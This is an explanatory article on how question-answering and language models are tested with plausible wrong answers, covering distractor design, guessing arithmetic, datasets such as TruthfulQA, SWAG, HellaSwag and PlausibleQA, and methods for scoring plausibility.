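# Testing question-answering models with plausible wrong answers

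## What a plausible wrong answer is and why testers use it

Question-answering models, now mostly large language models, are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers test them on questions with known answers, and very often also offer some wrong answers to see whether the model chooses one. For the question "What is the capital of the USA?", the wrong answers might be New York and Memphis. Memphis is a weak test because a model can rule it out with only a rough idea of which American cities are famous. To reject New York, the model needs some knowledge of the capital in particular. *Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful* (Mozafari, Abdallah et al., 2025) uses this pair of cities to introduce PlausibleQA, its dataset of wrong answers graded for plausibility.

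The *key* is the answer that a test marks as correct, here Washington. A *distractor* is a wrong answer that the tester shows the model, either as an option in a list or inside a text. A *plausible wrong answer* is one that someone with partial knowledge could mistake for the right one. A *plausibility score* is a number for how likely an answer seems to be correct, whether or not it is. Mozafari and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, 0.95 for New York and 0.15 for Memphis. *Robustness* here means a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when a tester shows it plausible wrong ones. Saying that a model "knows" an answer means only that it reliably gives that answer.

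### Plausible and correct

Plausibility and correctness are separate properties. A wrong answer is still wrong however many people would guess it, and it can seem more plausible than the correct one. For example, someone who knew little about Australia would probably think Sydney was more likely to be the capital than Canberra, the correct answer.

A good distractor is plausible but entirely wrong, and it is hard to write one that is both. Ludewig, Schwerter and McElvany (2023), in *The Features of Plausible but Incorrect Options*, call a distractor plausible if it reflects a common misconception and if a test-taker can rule it out only with the knowledge being tested. In their example, pupils must choose the best synonym of "king" from options that include "monarch" and "crown". The correct answer is "monarch", but "crown" often stands for the king, as in "property of the crown". "Crown"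 works as a distractor if only weak pupils choose it. If strong pupils choose it too, they do so because it is a defensible answer, and the question no longer separates those who know the word from those who don't. Right and wrong answers are usually easier to separate for facts such as capital cities than for synonyms, though the wording still matters. New York was the capital of the United States until 1790, so a distractor of "New York" could be the correct answer if the question is about the first years of the republic.

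### Four ways to put a wrong answer to a model

A tester can show New York to a model alone, beside the key, with the key removed, or inside a text.

When testers show a wrong answer alone, the model has to judge whether it is correct. The prompt that Mozafari and colleagues use gives the question and one proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and allows only "Yes" or "No". The model has no other answer to compare it with, and merely seeing an answer proposed can sway its judgment. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this effect suggestibility. In their example, a model with no information about a person named Kang Ji-hwan might put 60% confidence on 1980 as the birth year and, when asked separately, 60% on 1990. Testers also need evidence that the model accepts right answers, because a model that says "No"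 to everything will reject every wrong one.

A multiple-choice question lists the right answer alongside plausible wrong ones. For the capital of the United States, the options might be Washington, New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. The model only has to choose from the list, so it can answer correctly either by recognising Washington or by judging the other three less likely.

Removing the key leaves only wrong options, so the correct response is to decline them. Some testers put an option such as "None of them" in the key's place. Others delete the key and tell the model that it may decline. Questions changed in this way can be much harder. In *None of the Others* (2025), replacing the key with "None of the other answers" cut accuracy by between 10% and 92.5% of its original level, depending on the model. Several models scored below random guessing. The worst affected included GPT-3.5-Turbo,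 which was already old then.

Finally, the tester can put the wrong answer in a passage that the model has to read. The tester might take a paragraph about Washington and add a sentence about New York that resembles the question closely enough to mislead. AddSent, a dataset that Mozafari and colleagues cite as an early example, inserts such sentences. A failure here may have little to do with what the model knows about capitals, because the passage contained both the right answer and the wrong one that the model chose.

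### How weak distractors hide ignorance

Simple arithmetic shows how much the choice of distractors matters in a multiple-choice test. Suppose each question has k options, one of them correct, and a model knows the answer to a share p of the questions. If it guesses blindly on the rest, it picks the correct option one time in k, so its expected score is p + (1 − p)/k. *Optimum Item Difficulty for a Multiple Choice Test* (Sorum, 1958) already used this expression for human examinees.

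Few test-takers guess quite so blindly. Bechger, Maris and colleagues (2003), in *The Nedelsky Model For Multiple Choice Items*, describe a test-taker who first strikes out the options that he or she recognises as wrong, never the key, and then guesses at random among those that remain. If a model strikes out e of the k − 1 distractors, k − e options are left, and the expected score becomes

p + (1 − p)/(k − e).

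For four-option questions, the formula gives the following scores to a model that knows 40% of the answers and to one that knows 80%.

| Distractors ruled out (e) | Chance that a guess succeeds | Score if p = 0.4 | Score if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With three distractors as weak as Memphis, a model that knows two answers in five gets full marks. The test also stops distinguishing the two models, as the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.20 and then to zero.

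Penalties for wrong answers do not fix this. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring rules on 31 language models, describes the usual penalty from school exams, which takes off 1/(k − 1) points for each wrong answer on a question with k options, so that a blind guess gains nothing on average. But a model that has ruled out two of three distractors gains a point half the time and loses a third of a point the other half, for an average gain of a third of a point per guess. The model that can answer 40% of the questions without guessing would score 0.60 if it guessed this way on the rest, which is 50% higher than the 0.40 it would score without guessing.

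The formula also treats e as constant, which makes the test look more reliable than it is. If a model can rule out all three distractors on half of the questions and none on the other half, it scores 0.775 at p = 0.4, compared with 0.64 for a steady e of 1.5. A few carelessly written questions can therefore noticeably inflate scores on an otherwise decent test.

Han (2012), in *Fixing the c Parameter in the Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, describes an examinee answering two versions of the question "How many primes are there less than 20?" The correct answer is 8, but the examinee wrongly counts 1 as a prime and arrives at 9. The first version offers 7, 8, 9, 18 and "None of above", so the examinee chooses 9 and the question detects the misunderstanding. The second offers 0, 1, 8, 20 and 190. Because 9 is missing and the other wrong options are absurd to anyone who has just listed several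 primes, the examinee chooses 8 and the misunderstanding goes undetected.

Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, had the same worry about language models when they turned open trivia questions into multiple-choice ones. For "Which was the first European country to abolish capital punishment?", where the dataset marks Norway as correct, distractors drawn at random from other questions were "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6". A model can eliminate all three simply because they aren't countries. The plausible distractors, written by a language model, were Germany, Italy and Poland. Yet across eight small open models (roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters), scores with random distractors tracked scores on *free-form questions* (those a model answers in its own words, with no options) about as well as scores with plausible distractors did. This finding is only about whether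 two scores rise and fall together during training, which can happen even when one is much higher than the other.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence on the level of the scores. The researchers gave eleven models, from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemini 3.8 Flash, groups of five questions about a long passage, with one shared list of twenty possible answers. The models answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with answers to questions about other passages, every model did at least as well as on the ordinary four-option questions, even though the list was five times as long, so adding options makes a test harder only if the options are plausible. With the original wrong options on the list, every model lost accuracy. The researchers call this loss *elimination credit*, meaning the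 accuracy a model had gained by ruling out a question's own wrong options.

### What examiners already knew

Language-model testing inherited the multiple-choice format and the problem of guessing from schools and universities. *Check The Scoreboard* traces the practice of giving one point per correct choice to a 1916 paper by Kelly, and educators have argued about guessing for most of the years since. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) checks language-model tests against a 19-rule rubric from education research, and one rule is that distractors should be plausible.

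Examiners can also see from a class's answers which distractors worked. They commonly consider a distractor non-functioning if fewer than 5% of examinees choose it. In *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009) applied this rule to 514 questions from a nursing programme in Hong Kong, and also counted as non-functioning any distractor that stronger students chose more often than weaker ones. They found that 12.3% of the questions had no functioning distractor and another 34.8% had only one. High-stakes exams seem to have the same problem. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* reports that 68.3% of 2,948 distractors in exams from 2005 to 2007 fell below the 5% threshold.

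These percentages probably overstate how badly examiners write distractors. When nearly everyone knows the answer, few people are left to choose even a good distractor, and in the medical study, easier questions did have more idle distractors. Whether a distractor passes the 5% rule therefore depends partly on who sat the exam. Similarly, a distractor that fooled many models in 2023 may fool hardly any now.

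### When a distractor tempts

In the cases so far, a model that does not know the answer does at least as well as random guessing among the remaining options. A tempting distractor can make it do worse. Bechger and colleagues account for this with a number t, the attractiveness of a distractor relative to the key. With a single distractor, a guess succeeds with probability 1/(1 + t), which is 1/2 when t = 1 and 1/4 when t = 3.

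The same reasoning applies to questions with more options. Suppose a model cannot rule out any option on a four-option question, two distractors are as attractive to it as the key, and the third is five times as attractive. It guesses correctly with probability 1/(1 + 1 + 1 + 5), or one in eight, which is half the rate of blind chance. A model that knows 40% of the answers (p = 0.4) then scores 0.475, compared with 0.55 if it guessed blindly on the rest. As the third distractor becomes more attractive, the score falls towards 0.40.

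A score below chance is a sign of partial or mistaken knowledge. Someone who has never heard of prime numbers has no reason to prefer 9 to 18. Han reports that Lord noted this effect in educational testing in 1974, when he observed that weak examinees often do worse than random guessing would predict, probably because the wrong options attract them.

Language models do not spread their errors evenly either. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of social reasoning, includes questions with one distractor written by a human expert and two by an AI model. Over 7,645 wrong responses from 17 models, the expert's distractor drew 22.1% of the errors, where an even spread would have given it a third. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, provides more direct evidence. Its human question-writers marked in advance the distractors they considered strongest.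 On 346 questions, the models rated those distractors as more probable than the true answer about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing. However, the question-writers had labelled these distractors "partially valid", so some of them may be partly correct.

This arithmetic assumes that p is fixed, so a model that knows the answer gives it whatever the other options are. Robustness tests exist because this assumption may be false. If a model answers "Washington" to a free-form question but switches to "New York" when both are listed as options, p has fallen, and the multiple-choice score can be lower than the free-form score.

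### Rewording and shuffling

Other tests are also called robustness tests. Some reword the question and check that the answer stays the same. Others shuffle the options or replace the letters A to D with numbers, since models sometimes favour a position or a label. *Check The Scoreboard* uses both kinds of change to measure how far rankings move for superficial reasons. CircularEval is a strict version of shuffling. As Eltahir and colleagues describe it, a question counts as right only if the model answers it correctly under every rotation of the options. This cuts the chance of getting a four-option question right by blind guessing from 1/4 to 1/256.

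Such tests change the wording or the order but keep the same distractors. A model that can rule out Memphis as option B can also rule it out as option D. If all three distractors are that weak, it passes every rotation without knowing the capital. If it can rule out only two, the result depends on how it guesses between the remaining two cities. The model with p = 0.4 would fall from 0.70 to about 0.44 if it guessed at random in each of the four rotations, but would stay at 0.70 if it chose the same city every time.

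## How plausible wrong answers are made

Rewording or shuffling weak wrong answers does not make them more convincing, so a test depends heavily on where its wrong answers come from. Test-makers write them by hand, collect them from people's real mistakes, select them by testing candidates against a classifier, or generate them with a language model, as PlausibleQA does.

### Expert writing

An expert starts from a question and its correct answer and works out what a half-informed person would say. Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, give the example of a question about the formula H2O. Carbon, nitrogen and helium are wrong and on topic, but hydrogen and oxygen are better distractors because a pupil who half remembers the formula has seen both in it. The work is slow, and few people are qualified to do it. Balepur (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice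 Evaluation with LLMs?*, recommends that writers of language-model tests borrow rubrics from education, which cover known faults such as a correct answer that is longer than the other options.

A question writer may not notice when the correct option is talked about more than the wrong ones. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo and the answer is Paris, a guesser who picks the most talked-about city will be right. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, measured how often this works. They hid the question, fetched the five Wikipedia passages closest in meaning to the combined options, and credited each passage to the option it most resembled. Always choosing the option with the most passages beat random guessing by 0.9 to 5.9 percentage points on three sets of university exam questions, and by 9.0 points on SciQ, a set of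 science questions written by crowd workers.

The leak from the university questions is therefore small, and human examinees probably can't exploit it. Zotos and colleagues also asked 106 people which option the general public would be most likely to recognise. Their choices did not match the pattern in Wikipedia, and on some question sets they tended towards the opposite pattern.

### Recorded misconceptions

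A test-maker can base wrong answers on mistakes people actually make, rather than imagined ones. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. Each question comes with a set of true answers, a set of false ones and a source. Asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call this an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that is likely given the text a model learned from. A model that imitates its training text more faithfully should produce more of these falsehoods.

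The TruthfulQA researchers wrote their first questions by trial and error. They ran each candidate several times on the largest GPT-3 model, dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly, and kept the remaining 437. With that experience, they wrote another 380 without testing them. They acknowledge that selecting questions against a single model may have kept some questions only because their wording confused GPT-3, not because they involved a misconception.

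The best model tested in 2021, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. The human figure of 94% comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model described what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. By 2025, however, the highest-scoring models were often the most capable ones.

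Two outside researchers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements came from the outside researchers' own mistakes. The multiple-choice version had a more serious problem. In TurnTrout (2025), *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without access to the question. The false answers reflected real misconceptions, but they also differed from the true answers in ways unrelated to the facts.

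The TruthfulQA team responded with a version that has only two options per question, so that a model can no longer look for the odd one out. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that nearly all models score higher on it, and treats this as a sign that the extra options had not revealed much about the right answer. This is weak evidence, since random guessing also scores higher with two options. *Judging by the cover*, a University of Utah project, still found surface clues in the two-option version. Its cleaned subset keeps 476 of 790 pairs, on which a classifier that uses only surface features does barely better than chance.

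A teacher can also find distractors by setting students a free-form question, counting the wrong answers and using the most common ones. The 9 in Han's question about primes below 20 would show up in such a count. However, this method requires a record of students' answers, and an error that is common among twelve-year-olds may not mislead a language model.

### Adversarial filtering

People who write thousands of wrong answers fall into habits of length and word choice, and a classifier can learn to recognize those habits instead of learning the subject. Machine-written answers also contain recognizable patterns. Adversarial filtering addresses this by generating far more wrong answers than the test needs and keeping those that a classifier cannot tell from correct answers.

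*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the filtering method to build a test of common sense with 113,000 questions. Each question gives the start of a video caption, such as a woman taking a seat at a piano, and four ways it might continue. The correct answer is the caption's real ending.

1. For each caption, a language model writes a large pool of endings (1,023 in SWAG). Nine of them become the caption's current distractors.
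2. The program splits the captions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. It trains a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. For each caption in the test part, it finds the current distractors that the classifier scores below the real ending. It replaces two of these easy distractors with endings from the pool that the classifier scores higher.
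5. It returns to step 2 with a new random split and a newly trained classifier, and stops when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.

Let f(x) be the classifier's score for how real an ending x looks, and let x⁺ be the real ending. A distractor x is easy if f(x⁺) > f(x), and an ending y from the pool may replace it if f(y) > f(x). Splitting the data afresh in every round makes the finished dataset hard no matter which part of it a model later trains on.

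SWAG's classifier combined four small models that used features of style, such as sentence length and common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then saw the real ending among five machine-written ones, picked the best two, and marked each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish. The method needs this human check because a machine-written ending that the classifier labels as real may also be a good ending.

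| Dataset | Writer of the endings | Filter | People | Best model at release | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG (2018) | LSTM, a small neural network | Four small style models | 88% | Under 60% | 86.7% (BERT, 2018) |
| HellaSwag (2019) | OpenAI's first GPT | BERT-Large | 95.6% | 47.3% | 95.3% (GPT-4, 2023) |

Within months, Google's BERT, a much stronger model than any in the filter, nearly matched people on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *HellaSwag*. BERT still scored 74.8% when given only the four endings, without the start of the caption. When they restored the caption but scrambled the words within each ending, its accuracy fell by less than ten points. BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. When they ran the filter again with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy on the old endings settled at about 75%, because the pool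 contained too few that could fool it. With endings written by GPT, its accuracy dropped below 30%.

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them, and added longer passages from the how-to site WikiHow. One wrong ending was the advice to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. On the video captions, BERT scored 25.5% after filtering, but people scored only 60%, so many of the surviving "wrong" endings must have been reasonable. Human accuracy rose to 94% after several rounds in which workers' judgments decided which endings to replace.

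Zellers and colleagues estimated that reaching human level on HellaSwag would take a billion GPU-hours of training if algorithms did not improve. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3%, which is level with human performance. The test no longer distinguishes between leading models, and an audit found that many of HellaSwag's questions are faulty.

Adversarial filtering makes distractors that are hard for a particular generation of classifiers but not necessarily plausible to people. Zellers and colleagues describe HellaSwag's wrong endings as largely nonsensical to human readers. Someone with partial knowledge of driving would not fall for the two-second rule. Such a distractor tests whether a model notices nonsense, which was hard for models in 2019.

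### Asking a language model

Language models have since become good enough to write distractors on request. Zotos and colleagues gave five recent open models the question, the key and the number of distractors they wanted. The models repeated a distractor, included the key or returned the wrong number of distractors in only about 0.5% of cases. Older systems were much less reliable. In tests by Alhazmi and colleagues, one built on Google's T5 repeated the key at rates of 21% to 37%, depending on the dataset.

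Alhazmi and colleagues improved on simply asking a model for distractors by first showing it five similar existing questions with their distractors. They used GPT-3.5, which was long outdated by 2026. Six academics and doctors rated its distractors 3.51 out of 5 for difficulty, compared with 3.28 for the human-written originals. When the model also had to write out its reasons, the rating fell to 3.15. The raters saw only 30 questions, and expert ratings of difficulty do not establish that anyone will choose a distractor.

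### Testing each distractor on a model

In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) kept a distractor only if a model chose it. They wanted questions for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model answers questions and a program rewards each answer that matches the key. If three of the options are absurd, the model earns the reward without reasoning properly, and the training reinforces whatever it did.

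They measure the strength of a distractor by having the model answer the question several times:

strength = (times the model chose this distractor) / (times the model answered wrongly)

A distractor's strength is the share of the model's errors in which the model chose that distractor, or zero if the model made no errors. A distractor chosen in three of four errors has a strength of 0.75. A distractor chosen only once in eight attempts has the maximum strength of 1 if that was the model's only error.

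The curation loop runs for seven rounds on each question. The program first discards every original distractor that the model never chose. A second model, the generator, writes candidates for the empty places, and a candidate stays if the first model chooses it at least once. When all the places are full, the generator writes one candidate per round, which replaces the weakest distractor if it is stronger. Another prompt checks whether a candidate means the same as the correct answer, and the program discards any that do. Finally, the program selects the set of distractors on which the first model did worst, choosing only from the fullest sets it has recorded.

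In a set of 5,000 medical exam questions, the equivalence check caught 652 candidates, spread over 222 questions. One was "thiamine", where the key was "vitamin B1". But the prompt counts only identical meaning as a match, so a distractor that is arguably right without being identical, such as "crown" where the key is "monarch", would pass. The loop may even favour such distractors, because a capable model is more likely to choose an answer that is arguably right.

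One worked example describes a man who, five days after treatment for a heart attack, has unusually high oxygen in the artery leading to his lungs. The correct answer is a harsh murmur at the lower left of the breastbone. The model had always answered correctly before curation, which replaced the wrong options with descriptions of three other murmurs, each of which had led the model to answer incorrectly. In explaining one of these distractors, the generator attributed the correct answer's murmur to a leaking mitral valve, although the raised oxygen points to a hole between the heart's lower chambers. The distractor is still usable because the loop evaluates candidates by their effect on the model, regardless of the generator's reasons.

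Guo and colleagues tested how much strong distractors help in training two small models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They cut questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge, down to the correct answer and one distractor. Qwen2-7B scored 39.87% on the ten-option test after training with each question's weakest distractor, 46.66% with a random one and 46.98% with the strongest, so most of the gain came from avoiding the weakest.

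The full loop brought modest gains. Qwen2-7B averaged 42.62% across five medical tests after training on curated questions, compared with 40.89% after training on the originals. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.90% and 49.45%, respectively. Using a larger model to write the distractors gave no clear advantage. Llama scored highest, at 52.49%, with distractors it had written itself. In a sample of 200 responses from each condition, 26% were right despite flawed reasoning with weak distractors, compared with 11% with curated ones.

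A tester who used the loop to build a benchmark would choose distractors for their effect on one model, which could make the benchmark unfairly hard for that model. The bias may be mild, since the results hardly changed when Guo and colleagues measured the distractors' strength with Llama and trained Qwen, or the other way round. This suggests that many of the same distractors mislead both models.

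### Altering true statements

In advanced mathematics, changing one thing in a correct proof can produce a convincing wrong answer. Peng, Li and colleagues automated this for algebraic geometry in *Proof2Hybrid* (2025). They took 1,100 definitions and proofs from the Stacks Project, an open reference work, and removed those that leading models did not reliably judge correct. Five language models then each wrote six subtly false versions of every remaining item by altering a keyword, condition or formula. In one proof, a model changed "Noetherian", a finiteness condition, to "locally Noetherian", which is too weak for the next step.

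The program randomly keeps two of each model's six versions, so each item has at most ten distractors. Peng and colleagues used several models to avoid reflecting the habits of any one model, and drew at random from a larger batch to make it less likely that two models would contribute the same alteration.

Four other models then judge each distractor three times, giving 12 verdicts. A distractor is kept if between 7 and 10 of the verdicts are "wrong". With 11 or 12, the error is too easy to see. With 6 or fewer, the statement may be ambiguous or even true, because models that find no flaw tend to call a statement correct. The lower limit also removes the hardest distractors, which are false statements whose flaw is too subtle for most of the judges to find.

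Each question shows six statements and asks which two are true, and a random guess succeeds one time in 15. All six statements come from different items, so a model can't compare an original with its altered copy. Expert mathematicians checked all 456 questions and found that over 98.75% of the distractors were false yet plausible, and that in over 95% of the questions all four distractors were. The two figures are consistent, because if each distractor has a 98.75% chance of meeting that standard, all four will meet it about 95% of the time.

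Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in 2025, with 61.4 out of 100, and o3 scored 45.6. Both had also been judges, along with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. These four models had given at least two mistaken verdicts on every distractor that was kept, so the test was probably somewhat harder for them than for other models.

### Human and model-written distractors compared

Zotos and colleagues compared distractors written by five language models (three from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, Google's Gemma 4-31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B) with human-written ones for the same questions. The models' distractors resembled one another and were generally unlike the human ones. The overlap was greatest within the Qwen family, whose members probably share training data. The comparison counted only identical answers, so it would miss a match between "flu" and "influenza". Still, a benchmark with distractors from several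 models may be less varied than it looks.

The choice of model to write the distractors can create or remove a surface clue. On SciQ, picking the option most prevalent in Wikipedia beat guessing by 9.0 points with the original distractors and by 14.0 points with distractors from the largest Qwen model. With distractors from GPT-OSS-120B, the same strategy did 5.6 points worse than guessing.

Some questions in *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (November 2026) have one distractor written by an expert and two written by Qwen3-VL-32B, which used five frames of the video and the annotators' notes. On these questions, the expert's distractor drew only 22.1% of the errors, while the model's two drew an average of about 39% each. A distractor can also attract errors by being partly right, but this doesn't seem to be the main explanation here, because human raters answered 94% of a sample of these questions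 correctly.

Models might also recognise distractors from their own family and avoid them. Qwen models would then look better than they are, and more of their remaining errors would fall on the human-written option. The researchers found no sign of this. The human-written option accounted for 21.0% of errors by Qwen-family models and 22.9% of errors by other models, a small difference in the opposite direction. However, these shares of errors might not reveal a family advantage that reduced the number of errors without changing their distribution.

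## How plausibility is measured

To pick the most tempting wrong answers, a tester has to score how plausible each one is. PlausibleQA does this for 100,000 wrong answers to factual questions.

### Scores from a single list

Mozafari and colleagues took their questions from the test portions of three datasets, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions. They used a classifier to sort the 16,995 questions by answer type and dropped those that call for a description instead of a short fact. They then sampled 10,000 of the remaining 15,812, keeping the same mix of types. Most of the sampled questions have a person as the answer, and places are the next most common type.

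LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, wrote and scored the wrong answers. A single prompt included the question, the correct answer, and instructions to write ten different wrong answers, each with a plausibility score from 0 to 100 and a reason for the score. A program checked that the list had exactly ten answers, that the scores were in range and that no two answers meant the same thing. It counted two answers as duplicates if a separate matching model rated their similarity above 85%. If a list failed, the program raised LLaMA's temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) by 0.1 and ran the prompt again.

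Scores made this way take little compute but are coarse. Mozafari and colleagues noticed that they are often multiples of five, such as 10, 15 or 25, so they also had LLaMA compare the answers two at a time and choose the one "more likely to be correct". This prompt, too, contained the correct answer, and it told LLaMA to assume that the model did not know it. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and LLaMA compared each pair in both orders, for 90 comparisons per question and 900,000 in all. It made each comparison three times, and the majority choice counted.

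### From comparisons to strengths

The *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952, turns a record of comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a strength s, and the probability that answer a beats answer b is

P(a beats b) = s_a / (s_a + s_b).

New York, Chicago and Memphis are wrong answers to the question about the American capital. If a model compared each pair 15 times and produced the following record, strengths of 4, 2 and 1 would reproduce it exactly.

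| Comparison | Wins for the first city | Formula | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Chicago | 10 of 15 | 4/(4 + 2) | 0.67 |
| Chicago and Memphis | 10 of 15 | 2/(2 + 1) | 0.67 |
| New York and Memphis | 12 of 15 | 4/(4 + 1) | 0.80 |

Strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would fit equally well, since only the ratios matter. Real records rarely fit exactly. If New York had beaten Memphis only 8 times, no three strengths could match all three results, and a program would look for the strengths that make the whole record most probable.

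The *Plackett-Luce model* extends the idea from pairs to whole rankings by treating a ranking as a series of picks. Each answer's probability of being picked first is proportional to its strength. The second pick works the same way among the remaining answers, and so on until none is left. With the strengths above, New York comes first with probability 4/7, and Chicago then comes second with probability 2/3, so the ranking New York, Chicago, Memphis has a probability of 8/21, or 38%. With only two answers, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

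Both models have difficulty when the verdicts are too consistent. If one of the ten answers in PlausibleQA wins all 18 of its comparisons, a larger strength always fits the record better, so there is no best finite value. This problem was common in *Chronologic*, which uses Bradley-Terry to grade imitations of historical writing, because genuine passages tended to beat every distractor. *Chronologic* adds a mild assumption that keeps the strengths moderate, and warns that the gap between the winners and the losers then depends mainly on that assumption. The order of the answers is more trustworthy than the distances between them. The distances still matter when a test uses the scores as weights, as the QARA score does in measuring the share of wrong answers that a model rejects.

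In PlausibleQA, the single-list scores and the comparison scores correlate at 0.62 to 0.65, depending on the formula. At 0.65, one set of scores accounts for about 42% of the variation in the other. The 0.65 comes from the version of Plackett-Luce that Mozafari and colleagues use in their experiments. This version takes the list scores as its starting values, so some of the extra agreement comes from the method itself.

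### The check against people

LLaMA produced both sets of scores, so their correlation mainly shows how consistent the model is. To compare its judgments with human ones, Mozafari and colleagues selected 100 questions and five pairs of wrong answers for each. Three people judged which answer in each pair was more plausible for the first 50 questions, and three others did the same for the rest. The majority choice counted as the human judgment. The six participants were aged 18 to 45, and their education ranged from high school to a doctorate.

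| Difficulty | Agreement between LLaMA and the human majority |
|---|---|
| Easy | 87.06% |
| Medium | 81.21% |
| Hard | 69.09% |
| All | 79.2% |

Random choices would agree half the time. The percentages fit a split of 34 easy, 33 medium and 33 hard questions, so the lowest figure is based on about 165 pairs, and the 18-point gap between easy and hard questions is probably not due to chance. So the scores are least reliable on the hard questions, where testers would most like to know which distractor is strongest.

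It is hard to say how much of this is due to LLaMA. People also disagree when two answers are close, and Mozafari and colleagues don't report how often their raters agreed. *Chronologic* reports that, on rather different material, two human readers preferred the same answer in 66.7% of cases, and a reader and the automatic score agreed in 68.9%, though the researchers had deliberately chosen many close pairs. By that standard, 69% on hard questions may be near the best any grader could do.

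The raters also saw the answer key and were instructed to look up any answer they did not recognise. Like LLaMA, they had the correct answers and had to guess what would mislead someone less informed, so this check did not test whether the wrong answers actually misled anyone.

### One model as writer and grader

If LLaMA misjudges which wrong answers are tempting, it will write answers that reflect the mistake and then score them highly. It also has to score wrong answers without being influenced by the right one, which it may not be able to do. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) provides some evidence on both points. It uses LLaMA's scores to predict which questions other models will get wrong, on the theory that a question is hard if its wrong answers are about equally plausible.

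Their yardstick is Cohen's d. They split the questions into an easier and a harder half according to the scores, have ten models answer them (the smallest is Llama 3.2 3B and the newest are now well out of date), and compute

d = (mean accuracy on easier half − mean accuracy on harder half) / spread of accuracy between models.

A d of 1 means the gap between the halves is as large as the typical spread between models. The comparison covered three ways of getting the scores from LLaMA-3.3-70B, using 250 questions from each of four datasets. MuSiQue contains questions that require combining several facts, and QASC contains school science questions.

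| Way of scoring | MuSiQue | QASC | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| In pairs, with Bradley-Terry | 1.11 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| All answers in one list | 1.43 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.91 |

Scoring the wrong answers in a single list worked best on every dataset, although PlausibleQA had described pairwise scores as more realistic a year earlier. For a TriviaQA question asking which snooker player was nicknamed "The Grinder", LLaMA gave most of the wrong names 1 out of 100 when it scored them one at a time. The prompt included the correct answer, which probably lowered the other scores. When LLaMA compared the names in pairs, it repeatedly contradicted itself. A list partly avoids the problem of uniformly low scores because the model has to spread the answers out relative to one another.

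Hiding the key from LLaMA did not help. In the main experiment, with 2,000 questions per dataset, d ranged from 0.75 to 1.09 when the prompt included the key and from 0.51 to 0.83 when it did not. A model without the key may include the right answer in its list of wrong ones. When the researchers let LLaMA do this for a question about Alaska's most popular attraction, it gave the key, Denali National Park, a score of 100, and the scores of the other attractions dropped sharply. This is a good reason to supply the key, even if doing so influences the grading.

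The choice of grader matters more. When Qwen 2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B replaced the 70B model, d ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 and fell by more than half on most datasets. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest d for each dataset.

One of those settings corrects for fame. LLaMA tends to list well-known answers first, although its scores show no clear link with fame. The correction multiplies each score by 1 − α × popularity, where popularity runs from 0 to 1 and comes from Wikipedia page views. For the question "Who is regarded as the father of modern behaviorism?" (John B. Watson), B.F. Skinner starts with the highest score, 80. His popularity is 0.89, so with α = 0.5 his score falls to 44.4, below that of the much less famous Clark Hull. The correction raised d on all four datasets, but the search for the best α included zero, which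 leaves scores unchanged, so the correction could hardly have lowered d. The corrected score seems a doubtful measure of temptation, since fame is a large part of why someone would name Skinner or New York.

### How often people choose an answer

The most direct evidence that people find a wrong answer plausible is that they choose it. A tester can also ask people to rate the plausibility of each option, say from 1 to 5, though *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) reports cases where the top-rated option is not the one marked correct.

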